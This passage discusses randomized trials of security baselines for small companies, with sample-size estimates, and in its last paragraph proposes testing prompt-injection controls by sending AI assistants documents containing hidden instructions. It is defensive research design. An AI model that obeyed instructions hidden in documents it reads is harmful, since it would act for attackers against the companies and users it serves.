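A convincing study would decide by lottery which companies get the baseline. A government could invite small companies to apply for free help with certification, give it to a random half at once and make the other half wait a year. The two groups would start equally careful on average, so a later difference in breaches would be due to the help. Researchers should measure breaches using insurance claims or outside testers' results, because companies that have just improved their monitoring will notice and report more breaches.

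The main obstacle to a trial is the number of companies it would need. If 1% of small companies suffer a serious breach each year and the baseline halves that, a trial would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only half of the companies offered help finished the work, the number would rise to about 22,000 in each group. A government that already pays for certification could afford this more easily than a university, since choosing companies by lottery adds little to the cost of the help.

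A trial of AI controls could be smaller, because researchers can run test attacks instead of waiting for real attackers. They could recruit 200 companies whose AI assistants read documents from strangers, give a randomly chosen half of them a set of controls against prompt injection, and six months later send all 200 the same test documents with hidden instructions. If the instructions work at half of the companies without the controls and a quarter of those with them, 100 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would measure successful test attacks instead of money lost, and its fixed documents would not show how real attackers would adapt to the controls.
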